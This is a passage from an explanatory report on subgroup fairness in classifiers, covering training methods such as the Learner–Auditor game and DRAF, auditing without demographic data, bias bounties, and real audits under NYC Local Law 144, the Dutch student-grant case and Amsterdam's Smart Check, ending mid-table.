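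classifier's error + C × (group's score − tolerance)

The Learner tries to minimize this and the Auditor tries to maximize it. The score is the group's share times its gap in false positive rates, but the method also works for acceptance rates. If no group exceeds the tolerance, the Auditor does best by picking none, and the penalty is zero.

In each round of the simpler of the two algorithms, the Auditor searches for the group with the highest score under the average of all the Learner's classifiers so far, and penalises that group if its score is above the tolerance. The Learner then trains a new classifier to minimise its error plus the average of all the Auditor's penalties so far. After many rounds, the algorithm outputs all the classifiers, and the organisation picks one at random for each decision.

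The Learner can use ordinary training software that gives some mistakes more weight than others, because it can turn the penalties into a weight for each person. Suppose C is 10 and the only penalty is on a group whose false positive rate is too high and which contains 10% of the people with Y = 0. Wrongly accepting a member of the group then counts as 1 + 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 10 ordinary mistakes. Wrongly accepting anyone else counts as 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, because it raises the overall false positive rate and so narrows the gap between that rate and the group's.

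The answer is a mixture of classifiers for the same reason that the best rule in the three-type example used chance. With probability 7/10 that rule accepts types B and C, which puts women 17 points ahead of men, and with probability 3/10 it accepts only type C, which puts them 40 points behind. The two gaps cancel, and each option makes 10 mistakes. In the game, if the Learner always played the same classifier, the Auditor could keep choosing that classifier's worst group. By mixing classifiers that favour different groups, the Learner can keep every group's average gap small.

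The organisation has to draw a classifier separately for each person. If the three-type employer drew one at the start of the year and used it for every applicant, its gap that year would be either 17 or 40 points.

Kearns and colleagues prove a guarantee for a second algorithm, in which the Learner adds random noise to the penalties before each round of training. The guarantee assumes that the Learner always finds the classifier in its class with the lowest total penalty and that the Auditor always finds the worst group. Then, for any margin ν, the algorithm very probably produces a mixture whose error is at most ν above that of the best fair mixture, and in which no group's score exceeds the tolerance by more than a constant times ν. A fair classifier always exists if the Learner's class includes one that makes the same decision for everyone.

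The number of rounds grows slowly enough with the amount of data for the algorithm to count as efficient, but their formula still gives about 105 million rounds for 1,994 records, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence. The Learner also has to train many classifiers in each round. They therefore ran their experiments with the simpler algorithm, which trains one classifier per round but has a guarantee only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

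The experiments also lacked ideal solvers, and no efficient solver can be ideal on every dataset. Both players used linear regression to predict the loss from each answer and chose the one with the lower predicted loss. The penalty size, C, weakens the guarantee further because the theory allows a group's score to exceed the tolerance by slightly more than 1/C. The experiments used C = 10, which allows an excess of more than 0.1, while every tolerance tested was below 0.03. So the evidence that the method works in practice has to come from the measured results.

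### How the game performed on real data

Kearns and colleagues first tested the method on the Communities and Crime dataset, which has 1,994 records of American communities. The task was to predict from 122 features whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. Most of the 18 protected attributes concerned race, such as the share of residents in each racial group, average incomes by race and the racial make-up of the police. Each protected group is therefore a set of communities, such as those with many Black residents and few Black police officers.

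Most of the error curves had flattened out by 6,000 rounds. The method then offered a range of classifiers, from one with about 21% error and no measured unfairness to one with about 12% error and an unfairness of 0.025. That score could mean a 25-point gap in false positive rates for a group that makes up 10% of the data. Labelling every community low-crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The classifier with no measured unfairness improved on that simple rule, but only by about half as much as the most accurate classifier did.

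These figures come from the training data, so they show that the method can satisfy a huge number of constraints on those records, but not how it would treat other communities.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, extended the test to four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Protected attributes | Error from always guessing the commoner outcome |
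|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 128 | 18 | 30% |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 2,053 | 10 | 4 | 49% |
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 2,021 | 14 | 3 | 50% |
| Student (course performance) | 396 | 30 | 5 | 47% |

(The first paper counts 122 features for Communities and Crime. The Law School and Adult datasets were originally much larger, but the researchers cut them down to make the two outcomes about equally common.)

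The main question was whether the larger class of groups is needed, since equalizing false positive rates on each attribute separately is much simpler and might also equalize them in the subgroups. On the Law School data, the simpler method nearly achieved this. On the other three datasets, it produced classifiers with much higher subgroup unfairness than those trained with the game.

Reducing unfairness lowered accuracy more on some datasets than on others. On Communities and Crime, reducing unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005 raised the error from 12% to 16%. On the Student data, removing all measured unfairness added about 2 points of error, while the single-attribute method reduced unfairness no lower than 0.002 and added more than 3 points. The Student result is weak evidence by itself, because with only 396 records a classifier can easily fit quirks of the data.

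The game converged within thousands of rounds on the Communities and Crime and Law School datasets, but on Adult it was still oscillating after about 180,000. A few classifiers from the single-attribute method did slightly better than any the game produced, even on subgroup fairness. This would be impossible with ideal solvers, so the regression solvers must have missed some better classifiers.

Kearns and colleagues argue that a training run that hasn't converged is still useful, because it produces many classifiers that balance error and unfairness differently, and the organisation can choose among them. That is reasonable if the organisation checks its choice on fresh data, because picking the best of thousands of classifiers by their results on the training data favours those that did well by luck.

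They also tested whether their Auditor was missing unfair groups. On the Communities and Crime data, they protected only two attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and checked a grid of 400 groups directly. At the start, 61% of the groups scored above 0.02, and the highest score was 0.028. The classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often in communities with many white and few Black residents. This bias had reversed by round 7 and switched back by round 13. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 every group on the grid scored below 0.0028.

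The regression search worked well with two attributes, but searching over two is much easier than searching over 18. The later comparison by Němeček and colleagues gives a better idea of how the method does on harder problems.

### One opponent for many groups

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* describes DRAF, a newer method that reduces the work of training by using a single opponent however many groups there are. This opponent uses the classifier's scores to predict who belongs to which groups, whereas the Auditor in Kearns and colleagues' game predicts decisions from protected attributes.

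For each person, the opponent adds the weights it has given to the groups they belong to and subtracts the weights of the groups they don't. It then looks for a function of the scores that matches these totals as closely as possible. A close match means the scores differ between groups. The classifier and the opponent take turns, and the classifier learns to predict the outcome while making the match worse. On one dataset where the researchers tracked the weights, nearly all the weight ended up on a single group, so in effect the opponent had found the worst-treated group.

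Adding groups takes little extra computing time. In a test on artificial data, going from 16 to 16,384 possible subgroups increased the running time by 27%. However, DRAF protects far fewer groups than are possible. In the Communities and Crime data, 18 yes-or-no attributes allow 262,144 full combinations. Only 1,180 of these occur, and 1,175 of them each contain no more than 1% of the records. With a size floor of 1%, DRAF protected the other five and groups defined by one or two attributes, for a total of at most 653 groups.

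The researchers tested DRAF on held-out data, which makes the results more informative than those of Kearns and colleagues. On datasets with few small subgroups, DRAF did about as well as simpler methods. On Communities and Crime, it balanced accuracy and single-attribute fairness better than the researchers' own version of Kearns and colleagues' method. Fairness reliably improved for large subgroups but not for the smallest ones, even when the minimum subgroup size was set very low.

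On Adult, a version of DRAF that aims at equalized odds reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 80.4%, while subgroup unfairness, weighted by size and averaged over the two error rates, fell from 0.042 to 0.003. A competing method had the same accuracy and an unfairness of 0.009. About 76% of the people in the full dataset earn less than $50,000, so always guessing "less" would be that accurate. DRAF therefore lost more than half of the original model's advantage over that guess.

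### Adding constraints only when a group needs one

Němeček and colleagues also use mixed-integer optimisation for training. The solver starts with no fairness constraints. Whenever it finds a promising classifier, it searches for the worst-treated group. If that group's score is above the tolerance, it adds a constraint for that group. It stops when it can't find a group above the tolerance or runs out of time.

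Training takes surprisingly few constraints. For the largest class, which had about 56 million combinations of 12 attributes, it needed an average of 10, and no run on the five datasets needed more than 47. One reason is that overlapping groups often improve together. Another is that the measure weights each group's violation by the group's share, so a group with a share below 1% can't violate a tolerance of 0.01. Most of the 56 million combinations are probably far smaller than that.

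The result is a single deterministic classifier, which an organisation can publish and apply without making random choices. It may be less accurate than the best mixture, as in the three-type example, but it can be easy to read. Adding a small penalty for each feature used removed 54% of the features on average, usually with little change in accuracy.

For each of the five census datasets, Němeček and colleagues trained on 10,000 people and tested on another 10,000, with a time limit of four hours. They set the tolerance at 0.01, or 0.005 for the one dataset where an ordinary classifier already met 0.01. The trained classifiers met the tolerance almost exactly on the training data and slightly exceeded it on the test data, mostly by less than half its value. Accuracy fell modestly compared with training without fairness constraints, and in some cases hardly at all. On one dataset, Kearns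 and colleagues' method was less accurate and also exceeded the tolerance on the training data.

The methods differ in what they protect and how their developers tested them, so the accuracy costs below aren't directly comparable:

| Method | Groups covered | Cost in accuracy | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner–Auditor game | Infinitely many weighted sums of 18 attributes | 4 points to cut unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005 (Communities and Crime) | Training data |
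| DRAF | At most 653 of those possible with 18 attributes | 5.1 points (Adult, equalized odds, 4 attributes) | Held-out data |
| Mixed-integer optimisation | Up to 56 million combinations of 12 attributes | Modest, sometimes negligible | Held-out data |

Mixed-integer optimisation has the best evidence for groups defined by combinations of attributes, but it can train only fairly simple models. It handled weighted sums of features well, but with rules made of three alternative conditions, the solver sometimes had trouble finding a good classifier within the time limit. Searching for the worst-treated group scales much better than training. On the full datasets, with up to 378,817 people, the search usually came within 2% of its final score in a few minutes. An organisation with a large neural network could therefore train it with another method, such as DRAF, and use the solver to audit the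 result.

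## Protecting groups nobody listed

An organisation needs data on people's protected attributes to search for badly treated groups or train a classifier to protect them, but it often lacks that data. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) points out that American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, religion or sex, except to test compliance with lending rules, and that European data protection law makes such data harder to collect. Even an organisation with complete records may leave a group off its list of those to protect.

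Several methods are designed to help groups that nobody has named. Most of them reduce errors or flag suspicious patterns, which does not guarantee equal acceptance rates.

### Limiting the loss of the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A small group contributes little to the average, so its losses can stay high. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser that works well overall but badly for people with minority accents. If those people stop using it, the next version is trained on even less of their speech.

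Distributionally robust optimisation aims to reduce the loss of the worst-off group without knowing which group that is. The developer only has to choose a size floor α, the smallest share of the population a group can have and still be protected. The model is then trained to do well under the worst possible reweighting of the training data, up to some limit. Counting only the members of one group above the floor is one such reweighting, so that group's loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss.

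*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024), a successor, uses a simpler limit. Among N people, any group with at least αN members has an average loss no higher than the average of the αN largest losses.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on software that suggests the next word of a tweet. They trained it on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and had 1,000 online workers use it to copy tweets in one of the two dialects, which the researchers assigned. They fed the workers' answers into a simulation of users joining and leaving. Robust training raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%, but left the majority slightly worse off. The result is encouraging, although the workers may not have spoken the dialect they were assigned.

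### The arithmetic of yes-or-no errors

The guarantee is much weaker for yes-or-no decisions, where the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Suppose an employer gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. Those 100 applicants are a group that makes up 10% of the pool, and its error rate is 100%. Adding any 100 other applicants makes a group of 20% with an error rate of 50%. In general, if a classifier's overall error rate is e, the worst group with share α has an error rate of

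min(1, e/α)

The worst case depends only on the overall error rate. A classifier that spreads its mistakes evenly has the same worst case as one that makes just as many mistakes, all of them about disabled applicants. The only way to improve the worst case is to make fewer mistakes overall, which ordinary training already aims to do.

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves that if two classifiers both have a worst-case error below 100%, the one with the lower worst case always has the lower ordinary error. The proof covers a family of robust methods that includes Hashimoto and colleagues'. Hashimoto and colleagues' limit is also looser than the formula above, because their reweightings include many that match no group. With 10% of decisions wrong and a minimum group size of 20%, their limit allows an error rate of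 100%, although no group that large can have an error rate above 50%.

In practice, training uses a smooth loss instead of counting errors, so a robust method can produce a different classifier than ordinary training does. But Hu and colleagues show that for yes-or-no decisions, the robust method is equivalent to ordinary training with a loss that rises more steeply for large errors. This makes the model more sensitive to outliers, such as people with wrongly recorded outcomes.

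If the floor is low enough, a coin toss does better than a good classifier under the worst-case standard. A coin toss has an expected error rate of 50% in every group. The employer's classifier is right 90% of the time, but with any floor below 20%, its worst group has an error rate above 50%. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) cites a related proof from 2020 by Martínez and colleagues. The proof shows that when almost anyone may belong to the worst group and the group size is below a critical level, protecting that group leads to a classifier that gives every answer the same probability, which for a yes-or-no decision is a coin toss.

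Hashimoto and colleagues say their approach is unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the group it protects may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination.

### Groups that a simple model can find

The 100 wrongly judged applicants are the kind of group that Kearns and colleagues objected to protecting, because nobody could have picked them out beforehand. The limit is more useful if we consider only groups that the files define. In the four-type example, applicants who passed the test have a 90% chance of doing well and those who failed have a 30% chance. If the employer accepts only those who passed, it can expect to misjudge 20 of them and 60 of those who failed, or 20% of the pool. Those 80 people form a group with a 100% error rate, but no group that the files define has an expected error rate above 30%.

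Lahoti and colleagues build a similar restriction into training. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning, trains a classifier against a second model that gives each person a weight. The second model is trained to put high weights where the classifier's losses are high, and the classifier is trained on the weighted data. Because the second model is simple and its only inputs are people's features and recorded outcomes, it can't single out scattered mistakes. It has to raise the weights of whole regions of the data, such as people in low-paid occupations who earn more than $50,000. A more complex model could find smaller groups, but would be more likely to give high weights to outliers.

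The researchers removed race and sex from the data and used them only to evaluate the results. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it (0.5 is no better than guessing). The table shows the AUC in the worst-off group:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Hashimoto and colleagues' method | Adversarial reweighting |
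|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law students) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains on Adult and LSAC are small, and on COMPAS the worst-off group did slightly worse than under ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that COMPAS has too many wrongly recorded outcomes. They also found that a simple model could guess race from the remaining data with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. (Most people in the first two datasets are white, so guessing the majority accounts for part of those high figures.)

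Adversarial reweighting therefore depends on the same information that makes parity in every group impossible. If neither the files nor the recorded outcomes contain any information about sex, it cannot detect that the classifier performs badly for one sex.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a method that learns to divide people into groups from their features and trains a classifier for each group. It proves that any shortfall compared with training on the true groups is limited by how much the learned groups differ from the true ones. An organisation that doesn't know the true groups can't calculate this difference, so it can't work out the limit.

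### Training on proxy groups

If an organisation has a particular group in mind but no record of who belongs to it, it can use a proxy, a recorded trait that tends to go with membership. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (*Proxy Fairness*, 2018) tried this with a classifier that an internet company used to recommend local businesses. They wanted small, medium and large businesses each to be recommended as often as the correct answers in the data implied. Their proxy for size was the number of photos users had uploaded of each business.

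Adjusting the scores by photo count reduced the average error across the true size groups from 9.3 to 6.6 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adjusting by actual size would have reduced it to 0.3 points. So using photo count as a proxy achieved a little under a third of the reduction possible with actual size.

The results were better on the Adult data, where adjusting for sex reduced the average error across racial groups from 3.7 to 2.2 points, almost as much as adjusting for race itself, which reduced it to 2.1. These are averages, though, so one racial group could have done worse while the others improved. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen proxy can make both fairness and accuracy worse.

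Sometimes the groups a model serves unequally are the wrong groups to use when training it to be fairer. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for reading chest X-rays that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. The model was using chest drains and ECG wires as shortcuts to a diagnosis, and these appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays.

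Alloula and colleagues recreated the problem in four datasets of images and text. Each had a misleading clue that matched the right answer in 95% of the training examples for one group and 80% for another, but was useless in the test data. When they applied bias-reduction methods to those two groups, overall performance fell below that of ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by the clue and the outcome worked much better, as these averages for two of the methods show:

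| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two groups with the disparity | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Groups defined by the clue and the outcome | 77.9% | 3.2 points |

Mislabelling up to 10% of people did little harm to these two methods, and they beat ordinary training even with more errors. Randomly chosen groups usually made performance worse.

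An organisation that knows why a gap exists may therefore be able to reduce it without recording the protected attribute. In these experiments, however, the researchers had created the cause, so they knew which clue to use. Someone with a real model has to find the cause first. They also still need to know the protected attribute for at least some people in order to check that the gap has closed.

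### Predicting the missing attribute

Auditors often estimate a missing attribute from other information, such as a surname or address. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes such estimates as valuable for measuring fairness even though they add error. That error can make a real gap between groups look smaller or make a gap appear where none exists.

Suppose an employer accepts 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. An auditor's program mislabels a random fifth of each sex. Among the people it labels women, the acceptance rate is (24 + 10)/100 = 34%, and among those it labels men, it is (6 + 40)/100 = 46%. The gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20.

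The opposite happens when the prediction and the decision depend on the same feature. Consider these 200 applicants:

| | Women with a career break | Men with a career break | Women without one | Men without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would do well | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Would not do well | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Among an employer's applicants, 50 women and 50 men would do well in the job. The employer accepts everyone without a career break, including 25 of these women and 25 of these men, so it satisfies equal opportunity. An auditor who sees only career breaks and outcomes, and not sex, can best predict sex from the breaks by labeling everyone with a break a woman and everyone else a man. These labels are right for 75% of applicants. Among applicants who would do well, the auditor then finds that the employer accepted none of those labeled women and all of those labeled men.

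Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues proved in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) that this can happen even with the most accurate possible predictor. They also used seven predictors of sex to estimate a gap in true positive rates on the Adult data. The true gap was 11.5 points. The least accurate predictor, right 82.7% of the time, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points. Another was right 83.8% of the time but put the gap at 20.5 points. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a predictor is suitable for an audit.

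Awasthi and colleagues also prove that no predictor can guarantee a good estimate unless the auditor has some records with features, outcomes and true attributes together. Without such records, two populations can look identical to the auditor even though the true gap is zero in one and 100 points in the other. A small sample of true attributes can solve this, and they designed a method for choosing whom to include so that fewer people are needed. They also warn that guessing people's gender can harm those who are misclassified, and that a program built for an audit may later be used for something else.

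### Searching for groups that do badly

An auditor can search the recorded features for any group that does badly, instead of predicting a particular attribute. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) introduced Zhang and Neill's bias scan, which looks for the group whose outcomes depart most from a model's predictions. The scan measures the departure as a multiple of the predicted odds. For example, if a model gives everyone in a group a 50% chance of reoffending, the predicted odds are 1 to 1. If two-thirds of them reoffend, the actual odds are 2 to 1, so the multiple is 2.

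To allow for chance, the scan estimates how bad the worst group would look if the model's predictions were right. It generates many artificial sets of outcomes on that assumption and runs the same search on each. The worst group in the real data counts as a discovery only if it stands out more than the worst group in nearly all the artificial sets. Because every set goes through the same search, the test accounts for the number of groups searched.

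Bias scan requires outcome data, and it finds wrong predictions rather than unequal acceptance rates. Clustering tools can search for unequal decisions without outcome data, and one such tool had a large test in a Dutch case.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education gave risk scores to students who received a grant for living away from their parents, to help decide whose address to check. The score depended mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, and 60 or more counted as high risk. An 18-year-old at the lowest vocational level who lived 500 metres from home scored 120, while an 18-year-old at university who lived 60 kilometres away scored 16.

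The rule didn't use ethnicity, but it disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether a clustering tool could have pointed to the problem without data on students' origins. The tool starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which the decisions vary most and splits it into two sets of students with similar features. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough and at least one is flagged as often as the original cluster or more. For 214,599 students in 2014, it found three clusters:

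| Cluster | Students | Flagged as high risk | Non-European migration background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often living far from home | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| More students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, often living near home | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The tool formed the clusters using 80% of the students, and each cluster's flag rate was almost the same among the other 20%. In the 2019 data, it found two clusters, with 17% and 46% of students flagged.

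The flag rates alone are weak evidence of discrimination. The tool grouped students by the same three features that the score used, so it was likely to find clusters with different rates whether or not the rule was justified. The finding matters because of the last column, which required data on origin that Statistics Netherlands supplied as totals for each combination of education, age and distance. The researchers also already knew about the disparity from an earlier audit.

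They present the tool as a starting point for human experts. Here it could have prompted someone to ask who the vocational students living near their parents were. But one successful case doesn't show how often the tool would flag clusters that are no cause for concern.

Their simulations do show how to avoid some false discoveries. When every cluster had the same true average, the tool still reported substantial differences if it measured them on the data it had used to form the clusters. These differences disappeared when it measured them on fresh data. Testing several clusters also produced too many false alarms until the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

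Even with fresh data, a model trained on purely random outcomes gave different average predictions to different clusters, and a standard test flagged this as bias. The researchers offer another test that allows for such accidental differences, but leave users to choose which test to use. The accidental differences still matter to someone who wants to know whether the model treats people differently, because they are real differences in its predictions.

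### Bias bounties

A company can also invite outsiders to search for groups its model treats badly. In 2021 Twitter ran a week-long contest, with human judges, to find bias in how it cropped images. Globus-Harris and colleagues propose bias bounties with automatic judging. Each entry must include a group and a model that predicts better for that group than the current one, which rules out complaints about groups whose outcomes are simply hard to predict.

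If an entry passes the test, the system uses the new model for members of the group and the old model for everyone else. Suppose the group makes up 10% of the population and the new model reduces the group's error rate from 30% to 20%. The overall error rate falls by 0.1 × 10 = 1 percentage point, because nothing changes for people outside the group. If every accepted entry must reduce overall error by at least one point, at most 100 can be accepted. A company that pays in proportion to the improvement can therefore limit the total prize money in advance.

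Groups can overlap, so a later repair may undo part of an earlier one. For example, after one repair reduces errors for disabled applicants, a new model for applicants over 50 could make more mistakes about those who are disabled. The system therefore rechecks the earlier groups after each repair. If an older version was clearly better for one of them, the system uses that version for that group's members again.

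The company has to test all the entries on data that contestants haven't seen. Contestants could still learn about these data by trial and error, so the system tells them only whether it accepted an entry. The amount of test data needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, but it is large even for a few entries. For up to a million entries, 95% confidence and a target improvement of one percentage point in overall error, Globus-Harris and colleagues' formula gives about 1.1 billion records. They mention more refined techniques that would reduce this about tenfold. With a target of five points, the formula gives about 9 million records, but no group that makes up less than 5% of the population could produce an improvement that large. These are worst-case figures, and a real contest might need far fewer records.

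A bounty programme can add groups after training, but the repaired classifier is still deterministic, so the impossibility theorem still applies to it. Suppose someone reports the 60-point gap in acceptance rates between women and men among types 1 and 4. To win the bounty, they need a model that makes fewer errors on those types. No such model exists, because the employer already accepts the people with a 90% chance of doing well and rejects those with a 30% chance. The system rejects the entry, so the gap remains, as do the unequal error rates of 10% for type 1 and 30% for type 4.

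The programme can find only errors that show up in the company's data so, like a calibration check, it misses biased ratings. Contestants also can't make up for data that contain few typical members of a group or lack the features that would predict that group's outcomes. But if a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, the company has a good reason to collect better data on that group. An American employer may also be unable to use some winning entries, because a separate model for one race or sex can amount to a separate cut-off.

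*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reviews existing programmes and reports objections to companies running their own. Critics see a conflict of interest and say companies have little incentive to act on what contestants find. They want affected communities to own the programmes, and they want outside incentives for companies to take part. Automatic repairs partly address the concern about companies failing to act, because a company can't quietly ignore a winning entry. But the company still chooses the test data, the definition of an error and the smallest improvement that counts.

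## Judging a published fairness claim

An employer that has chosen its groups and checked them will probably want to tell applicants that its classifier is fair. Outsiders can check such a claim only if it states seven things:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute | Sex (women and men), as applicants reported it |
| Class of groups | All applicants, and every group defined by race, by age (under 40, or 40 and over) or by both |
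| Measure | Gap between women's and men's acceptance rates inside each group |
| Tolerance | At most 5 percentage points |
| Smallest group covered | 200 women and 200 men |
| Population and date | Everyone who applied for a warehouse job in the first half of 2026 |
| New groups | If anyone names another group, the employer publishes its gap within 60 days and explains whether it will act |

If the claim doesn't name the class of groups, it is either false or weaker than it sounds. If it means that women and men have equal acceptance rates in every possible group, it is false for any deterministic classifier outside the two exceptions. If it means only that the overall rates are equal, a classifier that rejects every Black woman can satisfy it. Leaving out the sensitive attribute is also misleading, because a reader worried about race can't tell that the employer compared acceptance rates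 only by sex.

The measure matters because a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity but not statistical parity. Naming a measure doesn't show which groups it covers. Of the 20 fairness measures that Bian and You list, 14 are defined for a single sensitive attribute.

A fairness claim that doesn't state a tolerance, the largest difference it allows between groups, is almost certainly false if it means exact equality and can't be proved wrong if it means approximate equality. An employer can get a result of "no statistically significant difference" by testing very few people, so that result can't replace a tolerance.

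A claim that sets no minimum group size covers groups so small that they can satisfy it only by luck. In a group of one woman and two men, the gap can only be 0, 50 or 100 points. If the claim doesn't specify a population and date, a software vendor can quote results from other employers' applicants or from an older version of the product. The example claim needs no margins of error because it describes past decisions, but a promise about next year's applicants would need them.

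For the last item, an employer can safely promise to measure the gap in any group someone names and publish the result. Promising to close the gap, whichever group is named, would amount to promising fairness to every possible group, which is impossible.

### New York City's hiring audits

Employers in New York City may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) also gives candidates ten business days' notice of the tool's use. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. They cover two sexes, seven race or ethnicity categories and the 14 combinations of the two. For each group, the auditor reports

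impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The rule contains an invented audit of a tool that screens résumés. These are some of its rows, with the sexes compared with each other and the combinations compared with white men:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
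| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.84 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

As a rule of thumb, American enforcement agencies treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Only Native American women have a ratio below that here. They are 0.7% of the applicants, and the audit rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2%. The auditor still has to justify the exclusion and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

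That ratio is weak evidence by itself, since selecting one more of the 17 women would raise it to 0.90. Even the ratio for Black men, a much larger group, would fall to 0.797 if the tool had selected one fewer of them. The size of the gaps therefore matters as well as which side of 0.8 each ratio falls on.

Adding up the rows also exposes a mistake. The rule's separate table for race gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 0.97, but their overall rate can't be 50% if it is 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. The combined rows give a rate of 172/395, or 43.5%, and a ratio of 0.84.

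Another 250 people are missing from the calculations because their sex or race is unknown. In the worst case for women, all 250 are women whom the tool rejected, and the women's ratio falls from 0.98 to 0.81. If all 250 are instead Black men whom the tool rejected, the ratio for Black men is 0.38. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show that the comparison by sex is much less sensitive to the missing data than the comparison by combinations of sex and race.

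The 2% floor is a poor guide to which results are reliable because it is a percentage, not a number of people. In the rule's other example, which has 168 applicants, a group of four is above the floor. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,999.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss disparities in who gets selected. Suppose half of 100 women and half of 100 men score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The impact ratio is 1.00, but an employer that interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

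Of the seven items, the law specifies the attributes, the groups, the measure and the floor, and it requires employers to explain where the data came from. It has no procedure for adding a new group, such as disabled applicants. It also sets no tolerance, so an employer can comply with the law whatever rates its published audit reports.

### What reviewers found in New York

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Some employers and vendors drew much stronger conclusions than the audits supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group.

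At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, and every such ratio came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together. Some race or sex data were missing in 83% of the audits. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

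Some of the data had little to do with the employer that posted the audit. The rule allows auditors to pool records from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how many came from that one. If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data instead. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which don't measure how a tool treats anyone.

Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer has broken it. This difficulty in interpreting the figures is called "null compliance", after an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024).

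Enforcement was weak too. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

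The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it declined to set up a process for finding violations no one had complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

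### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made a more ambitious claim about Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on "almost all sensitive characteristics". That sentence doesn't identify the exceptions, the measure used or the size of the remaining gaps.

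The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run further tests on its records. The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background. For the original version, the results by nationality were:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
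| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

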